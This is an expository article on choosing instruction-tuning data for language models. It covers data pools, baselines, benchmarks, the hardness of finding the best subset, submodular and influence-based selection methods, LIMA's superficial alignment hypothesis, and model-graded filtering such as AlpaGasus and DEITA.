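# Selecting instruction data for supervised fine-tuning

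## What instruction tuning is and where its data come from

In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on instructions paired with answers. Millions of these pairs are now available, and they vary greatly in origin and quality. The pairs used in training affect what the model can do and how it behaves, so researchers have looked for good ways to select them.

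The earlier stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, because the web text it learned from includes exam papers. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) starts from a related problem. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did much worse on tasks such as reading comprehension when the prompt contained only the task than when it also included a few worked examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suspected that instructions without examples were too unlike the pretraining text.

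Wei and colleagues trained a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions, then tested it on types of task they had kept out of training. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. When they trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions, the model did substantially worse on unseen tasks. On seven tasks where instructions were redundant, most of which involved finishing a sentence, FLAN beat the untuned model on only three. Models of 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at unseen tasks after tuning. Those models belong to an earlier generation, but the result is still relevant because many selection experiments use models of about 7 billion parameters.

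Instruction tuning is seldom the last step of training. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published training recipe, describes the standard order as instruction tuning followed by preference tuning, in which the model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better.

### One example and its loss

An example is one instruction together with its answer. Du, Zong and Zhang (2023), in *MoDS*, print several. In one of them the instruction is "Change the following sentence from the singular form to the plural form", the accompanying text is "The cat is drinking", and the answer is "The cats are drinking". Write $x$ for the instruction with its accompanying text, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. The loss on this example is the negative log-probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the answer:

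$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model predicts the answer token at position $t$ from the instruction and $y_{<t}$, the correct answer tokens before that position. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss.

For example, suppose each word is one token, ignoring the full stop, and the model gives probability 0.5 to "The", 0.1 to "cats", 0.8 to "are" and 0.9 to "drinking". With natural logarithms, the terms are 0.69, 2.30, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to 3.32. Almost 70% of the loss comes from "cats", the first word that depends on the instruction. Training changes $\theta$ to reduce the loss across many examples, and the main effect of this one is to make the plural noun more likely. Papers often report the average loss per answer token and call it cross-entropy, as *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* does (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz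 and colleagues, 2026).

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Du and colleagues print another example, in which the value of 2³ + 3² is given as 11 instead of 17. Training on that pair makes 11 more probable by the same mechanism that made "cats" more probable. Low loss on unseen answers does not guarantee good writing either. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, did not track the quality of their model's answers, and they chose by hand when to stop training.

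### Where the examples come from

The pool is the full collection from which someone selects. One way to build a pool is to convert datasets made for other purposes. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues took 62 public datasets, sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, and wrote ten instruction templates by hand for each dataset. For example, a translation pair becomes a request to translate "The dog runs" into French, with "Le chien court" as the answer. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, so a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment could also supply requests to write a review. Conversion takes little work because the answers already exist, but many of those answers are only a label or a short phrase.

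People can also write the examples from scratch. Thousands of employees of the software company Databricks wrote the Dolly dataset, according to its TensorFlow catalogue entry, in categories that include brainstorming, summarization and question answering. It holds about 15,000 examples, far fewer than the machine-generated datasets.

A teacher is a model that writes answers for another model, the student, to learn from. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 teacher-written examples and put the cost of reproducing the work below $600. They produced the examples with self-instruct, in which researchers show a model some sample tasks and have it write new ones with answers. Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite existing instructions to make them harder or more varied. Du and colleagues note that Alpaca's heavy reliance on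 a teacher made researchers worry about its quality, and errors like the sum above are a fair reason for concern.

The largest pools are mixtures of all of these. Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 are families of models with publicly released training data, and Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, rebuilt the pools behind them by fetching each source dataset whole and removing exact duplicates. The pool for Tülu 2 came to 5,817,792 examples, of which the original developers had used 326,153. For Tülu 3 the pool held 4,783,043 and the published training set 939,344. So the Tülu training sets are already selections, which people made by judgement and experiment. Some of the sources for Tülu 2 show how drastic those decisions were:

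| Source | Origin | In the rebuilt pool | In Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Open Orca | FLAN tasks with answers from GPT models | 4,111,858 | 29,683 |
| FLAN V2 | Converted academic tasks | 961,322 | 49,123 |
| FLAN CoT | Converted tasks with written reasoning | 398,439 | 49,747 |
| Evol-Instruct V2 | Instructions rewritten by a model | 142,802 | 29,810 |
| GPT-4 Alpaca | Alpaca instructions with GPT-4 answers | 52,002 | 19,906 |
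| Dolly | Written by Databricks employees | 15,007 | 0 |
| LIMA | Forum answers and hand-written examples | 1,030 | 1,018 |

Open Orca and the two FLAN sources make up 94% of the pool, so a sample drawn without regard to source will be mostly academic tasks in one form or another.

### What counts as selection

The budget is the number of examples, or sometimes tokens, that may go into training. A selection rule takes the pool and the budget and returns a subset, usually by scoring each example and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

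*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes selection from related methods by giving each example in the pool a probability of appearing in training. Selection sets that probability to zero for rejected examples and makes it equal for all the rest. Reweighting allows any probabilities, so some examples may appear more often than others. A curriculum changes the probabilities during training, for example by moving from easy examples to hard ones. Writing new examples changes the pool itself. Projects often combine these methods. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of LIMA's 1,000 answers themselves, so LIMA's results are evidence for careful writing as well as careful selection.

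General-purpose selection, which Du and colleagues worked on, aims at broad instruction following rather than a single task. Targeted selection aims at a named task, which is represented during selection by a query set, a small sample of examples like those in the task. Ivison and colleagues used 500 query examples for one of their tests but only eight for another, a set of 1,319 arithmetic problems. The two aims can favour quite different data. A worked solution to a word problem is an obvious choice for an arithmetic test, but much less obvious for a model that will mostly draft letters. Ivison and colleagues also worked between these aims, choosing single training sets to serve seven tests at once. For some of these sets, they took the query set from general chat prompts and used no examples from the tests.

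### Baselines

Random selection fills the budget with examples drawn uniformly from the pool. It needs no scoring, and it is the most important baseline because a selection rule that can't beat it adds work without improving the result. Ivison and colleagues found that many published rules fail to beat it on large pools.

Balanced random selection draws equal numbers of examples from each source dataset, and if a small source runs out, the others make up the shortfall. A uniform draw of 10,000 examples from the rebuilt Tülu 2 pool would contain about two from LIMA on average, while a balanced draw across the pool's twelve sources would contain roughly 900. A selection rule that beats the uniform draw but not the balanced one may therefore have improved results only by taking fewer examples from Open Orca.

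The full-data baseline trains on the entire pool. Du and colleagues report that 4,000 examples chosen by their method produced a better model than all 214,526 examples in their largest pool. This is good evidence that most of the pool was unnecessary, but weaker evidence for their selection method, because 4,000 random examples might also have produced a better model than the full pool.

The zero-shot baseline is the pretrained model with no fine-tuning. Nayak and colleagues complain that papers on targeted selection often omit it, and this can hide cases where one rule beats another but neither improves on the pretrained model. In some of their own settings, even the strongest rules did not improve on it.

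### The tests

A handful of benchmarks recur throughout the literature.

| Test | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects | Share correct |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 27 kinds of reasoning problem, such as logical deduction, chosen because earlier models failed at them | Share correct |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems with several steps of arithmetic | Share of final numbers correct |
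| HumanEval ("Codex" in some papers) | 164 Python functions to complete from a description | Share solved by a program that passes the tests, often within ten attempts |
| TyDiQA | Questions in 11 languages, usually with the Wikipedia passage that holds the answer | Match with a reference answer |
| SQuAD | English questions about a Wikipedia passage | Word overlap with a reference answer |
| IFEval | Requests with checkable constraints, such as a minimum length | Share of constraints met |
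| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests of the kind users make | How often a judge model prefers the answer to another model's |

Unlike the other tests, AlpacaEval uses a language model to score answers. Nayak and colleagues excluded it because of its cost. Ivison and colleagues note that training on answers from GPT models raises the score, so a selection rule that happens to favour such answers will look good on AlpacaEval regardless of how it does on other tests. Nayak and colleagues also dropped two older tests, MMLU and SQuAD, from their main experiments because scores on both are largely saturated, which leaves little room to show differences between training sets.

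### How selection became a question

Early evidence favoured using more data of more kinds. Wei and colleagues added clusters of tasks to FLAN's training one at a time, up to seven. Average performance on unseen tasks rose with every cluster except sentiment analysis and showed no sign of levelling off. Much of the later work went into building larger and more varied collections of instruction data.

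In May 2023 Zhou and colleagues suggested with LIMA that about 1,000 carefully curated examples could be enough for instruction tuning, on the theory that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining. Curating by hand is slow, so others soon tried to filter large pools automatically. By 2025 there was enough of this work for Zhang, Wang and colleagues to review it as a field in *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*. The field started from the idea that data quality matters more than quantity.

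Du and colleagues wrote in November 2023 that how to select data for a given model was "still an open problem". They reasoned that models differ in pretraining data, architecture and training, and therefore in what they can already do. A model may learn little from an instruction it already answers well, while another model may need exactly that instruction. If this is right, no fixed list of good examples can suit every model, and selection has to take into account the model as well as the data. Three years later, Xu and colleagues still define the value of an example by its effect on a particular target, for a particular model, at a particular point in training. They say there is limited evidence that data strategies carry over from one model size to another.

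## Why the best subset cannot be computed

The goal of selection is to find the subset that produces the best model. Nayak and colleagues write it down for targeted selection. Let $D$ be the pool, $k$ the budget, $P$ the distribution of examples in the target task, and $\theta_S$ the model's parameters after fine-tuning on a subset $S$. The best subset has the lowest expected loss on the target:

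$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = k}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\,[\ell(\theta_S; x, y)]$$

Nobody has the whole target task, so the average loss on the query set stands in for the expectation. Measuring how good a particular subset is then takes one training run, but there are too many subsets to test them all. There are about $10^{17{,}240}$ ways to choose 10,000 examples from 200,000. Even a pool of 100 offers 17 trillion ways to choose 10, and testing them all at one training run per minute would take about 33 million years.

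Choosing the best subset of training examples is hard because the value of each example depends on which others are chosen. A second copy of a good example adds little, and some examples are useful only alongside others. A huge number of subsets does not by itself make a problem hard. Finding the 10 tallest people in a group of 100 involves the same 17 trillion subsets, but it can be done by measuring each person once, because nobody's height depends on who else is in the group.

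In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, Zhang, Wang and Li (2026) prove that these interactions make choosing the best subset at least as hard as MAX-CUT, even when the value of every example and the size of every overlap between two examples are known. MAX-CUT is a standard problem in which one splits a network in two so that the links between the parts have the greatest total weight. In the proof, each example is a point in the network, and its value is the total weight of its links. A subset's value is the sum of its examples' values, minus twice the weight of every link that has both ends in the subset. This equals the weight of the links between the subset and the rest of the network. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best answer in every such case. This is a worst-case result, and a particular pool may be much easier.

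### Scoring examples one at a time

The usual workaround is to score each example separately and take the top $k$. According to Yin and Rush (2024) in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, the two assumptions behind this practice are that the value of a training set is monotone and submodular, and that the validation set, which serves as the query set, comes from the same distribution as the test set. They then count the compute used for scoring as part of the budget.

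Write $v(S)$ for the value of a subset, for instance the amount by which training on it reduces the target loss, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Value is monotone if adding examples never lowers it, so that $v(S) \le v(T)$ whenever $S \subseteq T$. It is submodular if returns diminish. For every $S \subseteq T$ and every example $z$ outside $T$,

$$v(S \cup \{z\}) - v(S) \ \ge\ v(T \cup \{z\}) - v(T)$$

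In words, an example adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains that small set. This often describes data reasonably well. For instance, the hundredth worked percentage problem probably teaches a model less than the first. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) lists training data among the things whose value may follow this pattern.

Greedy choice starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the example that most increases the set's value. Together, the two properties guarantee that the result has at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the value of the best subset of the same size. Because returns diminish, the separate gains from adding each of the best subset's $k$ members to the current set sum to at least the gap in value between the two sets, so at least one member closes at least $1/k$ of the gap. Greedy choice does at least that well at every step. After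 $k$ steps, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best value, which is always below $1/e$ of it.

Yin and Rush describe scoring examples and taking the top $k$ as a greedy algorithm, but the proof for greedy selection depends on recomputing every gain after each addition, and ranking computes each score only once. Ranking is optimal only if the examples' values add up. If the value is merely monotone and submodular, ranking guarantees no more than $1/k$ of the best value, and it can do that badly when the top $k$ examples are all copies of one another. With a budget of 1,000 examples, the guarantee is 0.1%, compared with 63% for greedy selection.

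The assumption about the validation set also matters. Ivison and colleagues had only eight arithmetic problems for one of their tests, which is a small sample of a task. Some subsets will do well on those eight by luck, and the more subsets a search considers, the more likely it is to return one of them. Nayak and colleagues prove generalization bounds for the related case of subsets that lie close to the query set.

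### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose the pool holds four arithmetic examples and the budget is two. A and A′ are nearly identical discount problems. B explains a notation for ratios, and C is a hard problem written in that notation. The values below are invented and can be read as points gained on a test.

| | A | A′ | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alone | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Together with A | – | 5.5 | 8 | 5 |
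| Together with A′ | 5.5 | – | 8 | 5 |
| Together with B | 8 | 8 | – | 9 |

Ranking selects A and A′, which have the two highest scores, for a total of 5.5. Greedy selection also starts with A, but then adds whichever item increases the total most. A′ adds 0.5, B adds 3 and C adds nothing, so it selects B and reaches 8, while the best pair, B and C, totals 9.

Ranking fails here because of redundancy, which greedy choice handles well. Without C in the pool, greedy choice would have found the best pair. With C, it misses the best pair because C adds nothing to the empty set but 6 points to a set that already holds B. Submodularity rules out such increasing returns, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. Greedy choice scored 8 out of a possible 9 here, but if B and C together were worth 900, it would still pick A, then B, and score 8.

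Testing every pair would solve this case, but a pool of 200,000 examples has about 20 billion pairs, and some useful combinations will have three or more examples.

### Where diminishing returns fail

Zhang, Wang and Li tested whether real instruction data contain pairs like B and C. They took 10 training examples from each of four datasets, covering general instructions, arithmetic, code and school science. They fine-tuned a model on each of the 40 examples alone and on about 120 pairs, and measured how far the loss fell on held-out examples from all four datasets. The interaction of two examples is the value of the pair minus the sum of their separate values. If value is submodular, the interaction can never be positive.

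With Qwen3-8B, a model of 8 billion parameters, the interaction was positive in 38 of 60 pairs of examples from different datasets. It was positive in none with two smaller models, Pythia-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The Qwen3-8B count is weaker evidence than it looks, because noise alone would make about 30 of the 60 positive. A further test on about 100 sets of three examples gives better evidence that interactions matter. Predictions from the examples' individual values missed the measured result by 0.014 on average, and adding the pair interactions cut the error to 0.004. However, that test does not separate helpful interactions from overlaps, and results from training on two or three examples may not hold when training on thousands.

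Greedy choice keeps a weaker guarantee if increasing returns are limited. The submodularity ratio $\gamma$ measures this limit. It is the smallest ratio, over all starting sets and all groups of examples that could be added to them, of the sum of the examples' separate gains to their joint gain. If the value is monotone, greedy choice secures at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best value, which is 63% when $\gamma = 1$. In the toy case, B and C are worth 3 and 0 separately and 9 together, so $\gamma$ is at most 1/3 and the guarantee is at most 28%. Zhang, Wang and Li derive a rough $\gamma$ of 0.60 for Qwen3-8B, which would give a guarantee of 45%, but they warn that this figure is a diagnostic and not a proven bound.

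Monotonicity, the assumption that adding data never hurts, also fails, and more plainly. In the same paper, Zhang, Wang and Li fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on subsets of a 50,000-example pool and measured the relative reduction in held-out loss across eight skills. Their best 1,000 examples gave a reduction of 0.694, compared with 0.548 for the whole pool. A random 1,000 gave 0.549, so the other 49,000 examples added no benefit on this measure. The theorem that supports their selection rule nevertheless assumes monotonicity. Nayak and colleagues also found that query loss sometimes rises as the budget grows. The training recipe may be part of the cause, because training on a larger set for the same number of passes also updates the model more times.

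### Estimating joint effects

If a subset's value is not the sum of its examples' values, researchers can estimate how examples act together without training on every combination. Metagradient descent does this by differentiating the final loss through the whole training run. Influence functions take less compute. They use an approximation around a single trained model to estimate how the target loss would change if one example were added to or removed from the training set. People usually judge a group by adding up the estimates for its members, which ignores interactions between them.

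Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair. Let $f$ be the target loss, $N$ the size of the set on which the model has already trained, and $u_i$ the direction in which example $i$ moves the parameters, allowing for the curvature of the training loss. The estimated change in target loss from adding a group $S$ is

$$\Delta f(S) \approx -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla f^\top u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2N^2} \sum_{i, j \in S} u_i^\top H_f\, u_j$$

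where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the target loss and $H_f$ the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature. The first sum is the ordinary additive estimate. In the second, two examples that push the parameters in similar directions usually produce a positive term, which shrinks the predicted improvement. Near-copies do exactly this. Examples that push in opposing directions can produce a negative term, so their joint benefit exceeds the sum of their separate benefits.

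Heo and colleagues use the formula to select data greedily. At each step, they add the candidate with the best combined score, which accounts for its overlap with everything chosen so far. They first checked the estimates on small models, where they could retrain without a group and measure the true effect. The pair term improved the ranking of groups by true effect in all six combinations of dataset and model.

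In the main experiment, they used Llama-3.1-8B and a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples. They fine-tuned the model briefly on a random sample and computed the quantities in the formula. For each of seven tests, they then chose 13,534 examples, or 5% of the pool, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on that set with five random seeds. They compared the results with random selection, ordinary additive influence, and three rules that rank examples by similarity to the target. LESS compares gradients, RDS+ compares the model's internal representations, and NV-Embed compares embeddings from a separate text model.

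| Test | Random | Additive influence | Best of LESS, RDS+ and NV-Embed | Interaction-aware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 58.4 (RDS+) | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 24.7 (RDS+) | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.1 (LESS) | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 62.1 (LESS) | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 (LESS) | 79.4 |
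| ECQA (everyday common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.8 (NV-Embed) | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.7 (LESS) | 79.9 |

The interaction-aware rule beat random selection on all seven tests and every other rule on five. It averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for additive influence, which uses the same procedure without the pair term. In this setting, scoring examples individually did worse than choosing them at random, mostly because it ignored overlap between examples.

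AQuA lowers the LESS average to 61.2. LESS scored 8.8% on this benchmark, where blind guessing would get about 20% because each question has five options. A score that low suggests the model stopped giving answers in the expected form. Without AQuA, LESS averages 69.9, just above random selection at 69.4, while the interaction-aware rule averages 72.8. The interaction-aware rule's lead therefore does not depend on the AQuA result, although it was measured with only one model, pool and budget.

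Heo and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the best subset. The pair term can capture the benefit of combining B and C, but a greedy procedure would still pick A first because C appears to add nothing to an empty set. Finding the best subset therefore still requires a search, even with better estimates of joint effects.

### Imposing a submodular objective

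Another response is to replace the true value of a subset with a stand-in that is easier to optimize. *TAGCOS* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) does this for general-purpose selection. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model. TAGCOS looks for a small set whose weighted average gradient is close to the average gradient of the whole pool. The reasoning is that similar gradients throughout training should lead to similar models.

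The procedure first fine-tunes a model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, then uses that model to compute a compressed gradient for every example. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the examples into 100 groups with similar gradients, and each group receives a share of the budget proportional to its size. Within each group, the procedure repeatedly adds the example whose gradient best matches the part of the group's average gradient that the chosen examples do not yet reproduce, then refits the weights of the chosen examples. An example that repeats a chosen one matches little of what remains, so the procedure avoids redundancy without a separate step.

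Zhang, Qin and colleagues describe the matching objective as submodular, but they prove only a weaker property. Their lower bound on the submodularity ratio is $\lambda / (\lambda + kG^2)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, $k$ is the number of examples selected, and $G$ is the largest gradient size. If $\lambda$ and $G$ both equal 1, their budget of 53,427 examples gives a bound of about 1 in 53,000. Splitting the work into 100 equal clusters raises the bound to about 1 in 535, which is still far too loose to explain good results.

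TAGCOS chose 5% of a pool of 1,068,549 examples to train Llama-2-7B. The resulting model averaged 48.4 on TyDiQA, MMLU and BBH, compared with 46.8 for random selection and 49.6 for the full pool. The margin over random selection depended on the settings. The average fell to 46.5 with 20 groups instead of 100, and to 46.6 with gradients from the whole warm-up run instead of its early part, both slightly below random selection. The objective also limits the method, because a subset that perfectly imitates the full pool should produce a model about as good as one trained on the full pool, which is not always the best training set.

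In *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026) later tested TAGCOS with a much smaller budget, about 1,350 examples from a pool of 270,000. On Llama-2-7B, TAGCOS scored about the same as random selection on MMLU (44.8 against 45.0) and TyDiQA (48.1 against 48.4), and higher on BBH (39.1 against 35.7). The test was somewhat unfair to TAGCOS because the paper studied targeted selection, and TAGCOS does not use information about the target.

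Zhao and colleagues' objective adds up each example's estimated relevance to the target and subtracts a penalty for every pair of similar examples. It is submodular by construction, but adding a redundant example can lower the total, so it is not monotone and the 63% guarantee does not apply. They acknowledge that they use greedy selection without any guarantee. On MMLU, their method beat LESS, which ranks examples individually, by 0.9 points with a budget of 5% of the pool, 2.2 points at 1% and 2.7 points at 0.5%. The full method also adds up to ten synthetic examples, but most of the gain came from replacing ranking with the new objective. The trend makes sense because each redundant example takes up a larger share of a smaller budget. But because the objective only subtracts for similarity, it can't account for a pair like B and C being worth more together.

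### What the best subset depends on

The best subset depends on every term in the original objective. Changing the target, for example, can reverse the ranking of selection rules. In Heo and colleagues' experiment, RDS+ was the best rule for GSM8K, but on SQuAD it scored 57.6, about 18 points below random selection.

The model matters because $\theta_S$ depends on where training starts. Zhang, Wang and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on subsets chosen for Qwen3-8B. The 1,000 examples chosen by LESS raised the Llama model's loss, while 1,000 random examples lowered it. Some subsets do transfer between models. The one that TAGCOS chose with Llama-2-7B also beat random selection on Mistral-7B, by 60.4 to 58.5.

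$\theta_S$ also depends on the training settings. Zhang, Wang and Li's rule learns how many examples to take from each skill, then ranks the examples within each skill. They compared it with an equal split across skills, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The two were practically tied with few added weights, differing by 0.008, but the learned split led by 0.046 with four times as many. Both comparisons used the same data, base model and budget.

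The pool determines which examples can be selected together. If C is useful only alongside B, it is worthless in a pool without B. The best selection method also depends on the pool. Nayak and colleagues found that gradients were the strongest basis for selection in one pool, but representations that took less compute matched or beat them in another.

The budget affects which examples to choose as well as how many. With 500 examples, Zhang, Wang and Li's learned split scored 0.601 against 0.666 for the equal split, but with 1,000 it scored 0.694 against 0.666. The toy case shows why no single ordering of the pool can be right for every budget, since the best single example is A or its near-copy but the best pair contains neither.

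## Quality as a reason to choose an example

Because researchers cannot find the best subset, they choose examples by properties they expect good training data to have. The most obvious is quality, which can mean at least four things: that an answer is correct, that it helps the person who asked, that it has the style a developer wants the model to adopt, or that another model acting as a judge gives it a high score.

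These usually go together, but not always. Suppose someone asks, "My train leaves at 9:40 and the station is 25 minutes away on foot. When should I set off?", and the pool holds three answers:

- "9:15."
- "About 9:05, which leaves you ten minutes to spare."
- A warm, well-organized page that shows its working, adds tips about tickets and luggage, and tells the reader to set off at 9:25.

"9:15" is correct, but it gets the person to the station just as the train departs. "9:05" is more helpful, though the subtraction doesn't give it. The page reads like a polished assistant's answer, but anyone who follows it misses the train by ten minutes. A judge that checks the sum would probably score 9:05 highest, while one that gives credit for detail might pick the page.

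Which of them makes the best training example depends on what the model is meant to learn from training. The page may do little harm if the model can already subtract and only has to learn a style of answering, but it teaches a mistake if the model is learning subtraction from these examples.

### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues emphasized style when choosing the 1,000 examples in LIMA. The set comprises 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 50 tasks from an academic collection, and 200 answers they wrote themselves. From Stack Exchange, they took the top answer to a highly rated question if it had a score of at least 10 and was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. They dropped answers written in the first person or referring to other answers. These filters selected for readers' approval and a uniform style, and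 they tested correctness only indirectly, through votes.

LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on this set. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. All four were the April 2023 versions.

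LIMA's most informative comparison was with a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, because both models started from the same LLaMA weights. People tended to prefer LIMA's responses, although Alpaca was trained on 52 times as many examples. But the two training sets also differ in authorship, style and length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of quality.

Zhou and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their quality filters and another on 2,000 unfiltered answers, then had ChatGPT grade the models' answers from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher. The filters also remove every short answer, so some of the difference may come from length rather than quality. Making the filtered set up to 16 times larger did not improve the score further.

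### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. As an argument it runs like this:

1. A model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining.
2. Alignment, which here includes instruction tuning, teaches the model which formats to use with people.
3. A model can learn a format from few examples.
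4. Therefore a rather small set of examples is enough to tune a pretrained model.

LIMA states outright that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which formats to use. It leaves implicit the claim that a few examples are enough to teach a format. Its results directly support only the conclusion, that a small set of well-chosen examples is enough for fine-tuning. The best evidence for the premises is a side experiment that added 30 conversations to a training set that had none. The share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45% to 76%, and 30 conversations seem unlikely to have taught that ability from nothing.

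In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (June 2026), Hassid, Adi and Schwartz tested the premise about pretraining by skipping it. They trained separate models for mathematics and code from random weights, on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, and gave pretrained Qwen2.5 models the same fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 14-billion-parameter models solved.

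| Training | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | LiveCodeBench V5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining only | 56.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| Both | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

The scores for pretraining alone use lenient rules for finding the final answer. Under strict rules, the MATH-500 score drops from 56.5 to 13.6, so many of the pretrained model's errors under those rules come from answer format. Lenient rules barely raise its scores on the competition problems.

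These results contradict the premise that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, at least for mathematics and code at this scale. They don't contradict LIMA's practical conclusion, because LIMA trained on roughly 9,000 times fewer tokens, about 11 million even counting all 15 passes over its data. Hassid and colleagues write that pretraining "remains critical", since their pretrained models always did better, and mathematics and code need little knowledge of the world. Models trained on one of the two subjects also did badly on the other, with or without pretraining. And answers at this scale often come from other models, so part of a student model's skill may come from its teacher's pretraining.

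Part of the dispute comes from vague terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace "knowledge" and "format" with a length. Let $T$ be a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with access to those weights:

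$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a long program without the model need only a short one with it. A small training set counts as such a program when its compressed examples are combined with the code that fine-tunes on them. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs of 151 kilobytes that reached strong performance on some tasks. Reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but far shorter programs were enough after post-training. So a small amount of data can produce strong performance, but reaching the best performance takes much more.

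Recent papers also weaken the premise about formats. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces effects of post-training to weights in a model's early layers, where they change how the model relates a question to a text, which is more than a change of output format. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) suggests that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier work on style implied.

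How to select examples seems to depend heavily on the amount of training. Selecting for style makes sense when fine-tuning a strong pretrained model on a thousand examples. A model trained on billions of tokens of worked solutions learns the skill itself from them, so I expect wrong answers to do more damage.

### Letting a model grade the pool

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 answers from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They then trained LLaMA models on these examples with Alpaca's script. With GPT-4 as the judge, the filtered-data model beat both the full-data model and one trained on 9,229 random examples. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter version with full-data Alpaca on 160 prompts, and by majority vote it won 63, tied 64 and lost 33.

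Tests with fixed answers show a smaller benefit. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Test | Random 9,229 | Top-graded 9,229 | All 52,002 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BBH | 31.9 | 33.8 | 33.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| HumanEval | 11.6 | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| MMLU | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 |

On HumanEval, the model trained on the selected data solved only one more problem out of 164 than the model trained on randomly selected data. On MMLU, the full data did better than the selected data. The grader rejected 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole pool, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's weaker coding. More data still helped after the bad examples were removed, since training on all 9,000 top-graded examples beat training on random samples of 3,000 or 6,000 of them.

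When ChatGPT grades examples directly, it gives most of them similar scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) try to fix this with DEITA, a method they present in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*. They took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it more complex each time. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions together, which brings out small differences. They did the same with the answers, which ChatGPT rewrote to be more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed. They then trained two small LLaMA models to predict the scores, so that a whole pool could be rated without ChatGPT scoring every example. DEITA ranks examples by the product of their complexity and quality scores and selects from the top, skipping any example too similar to one already selected.

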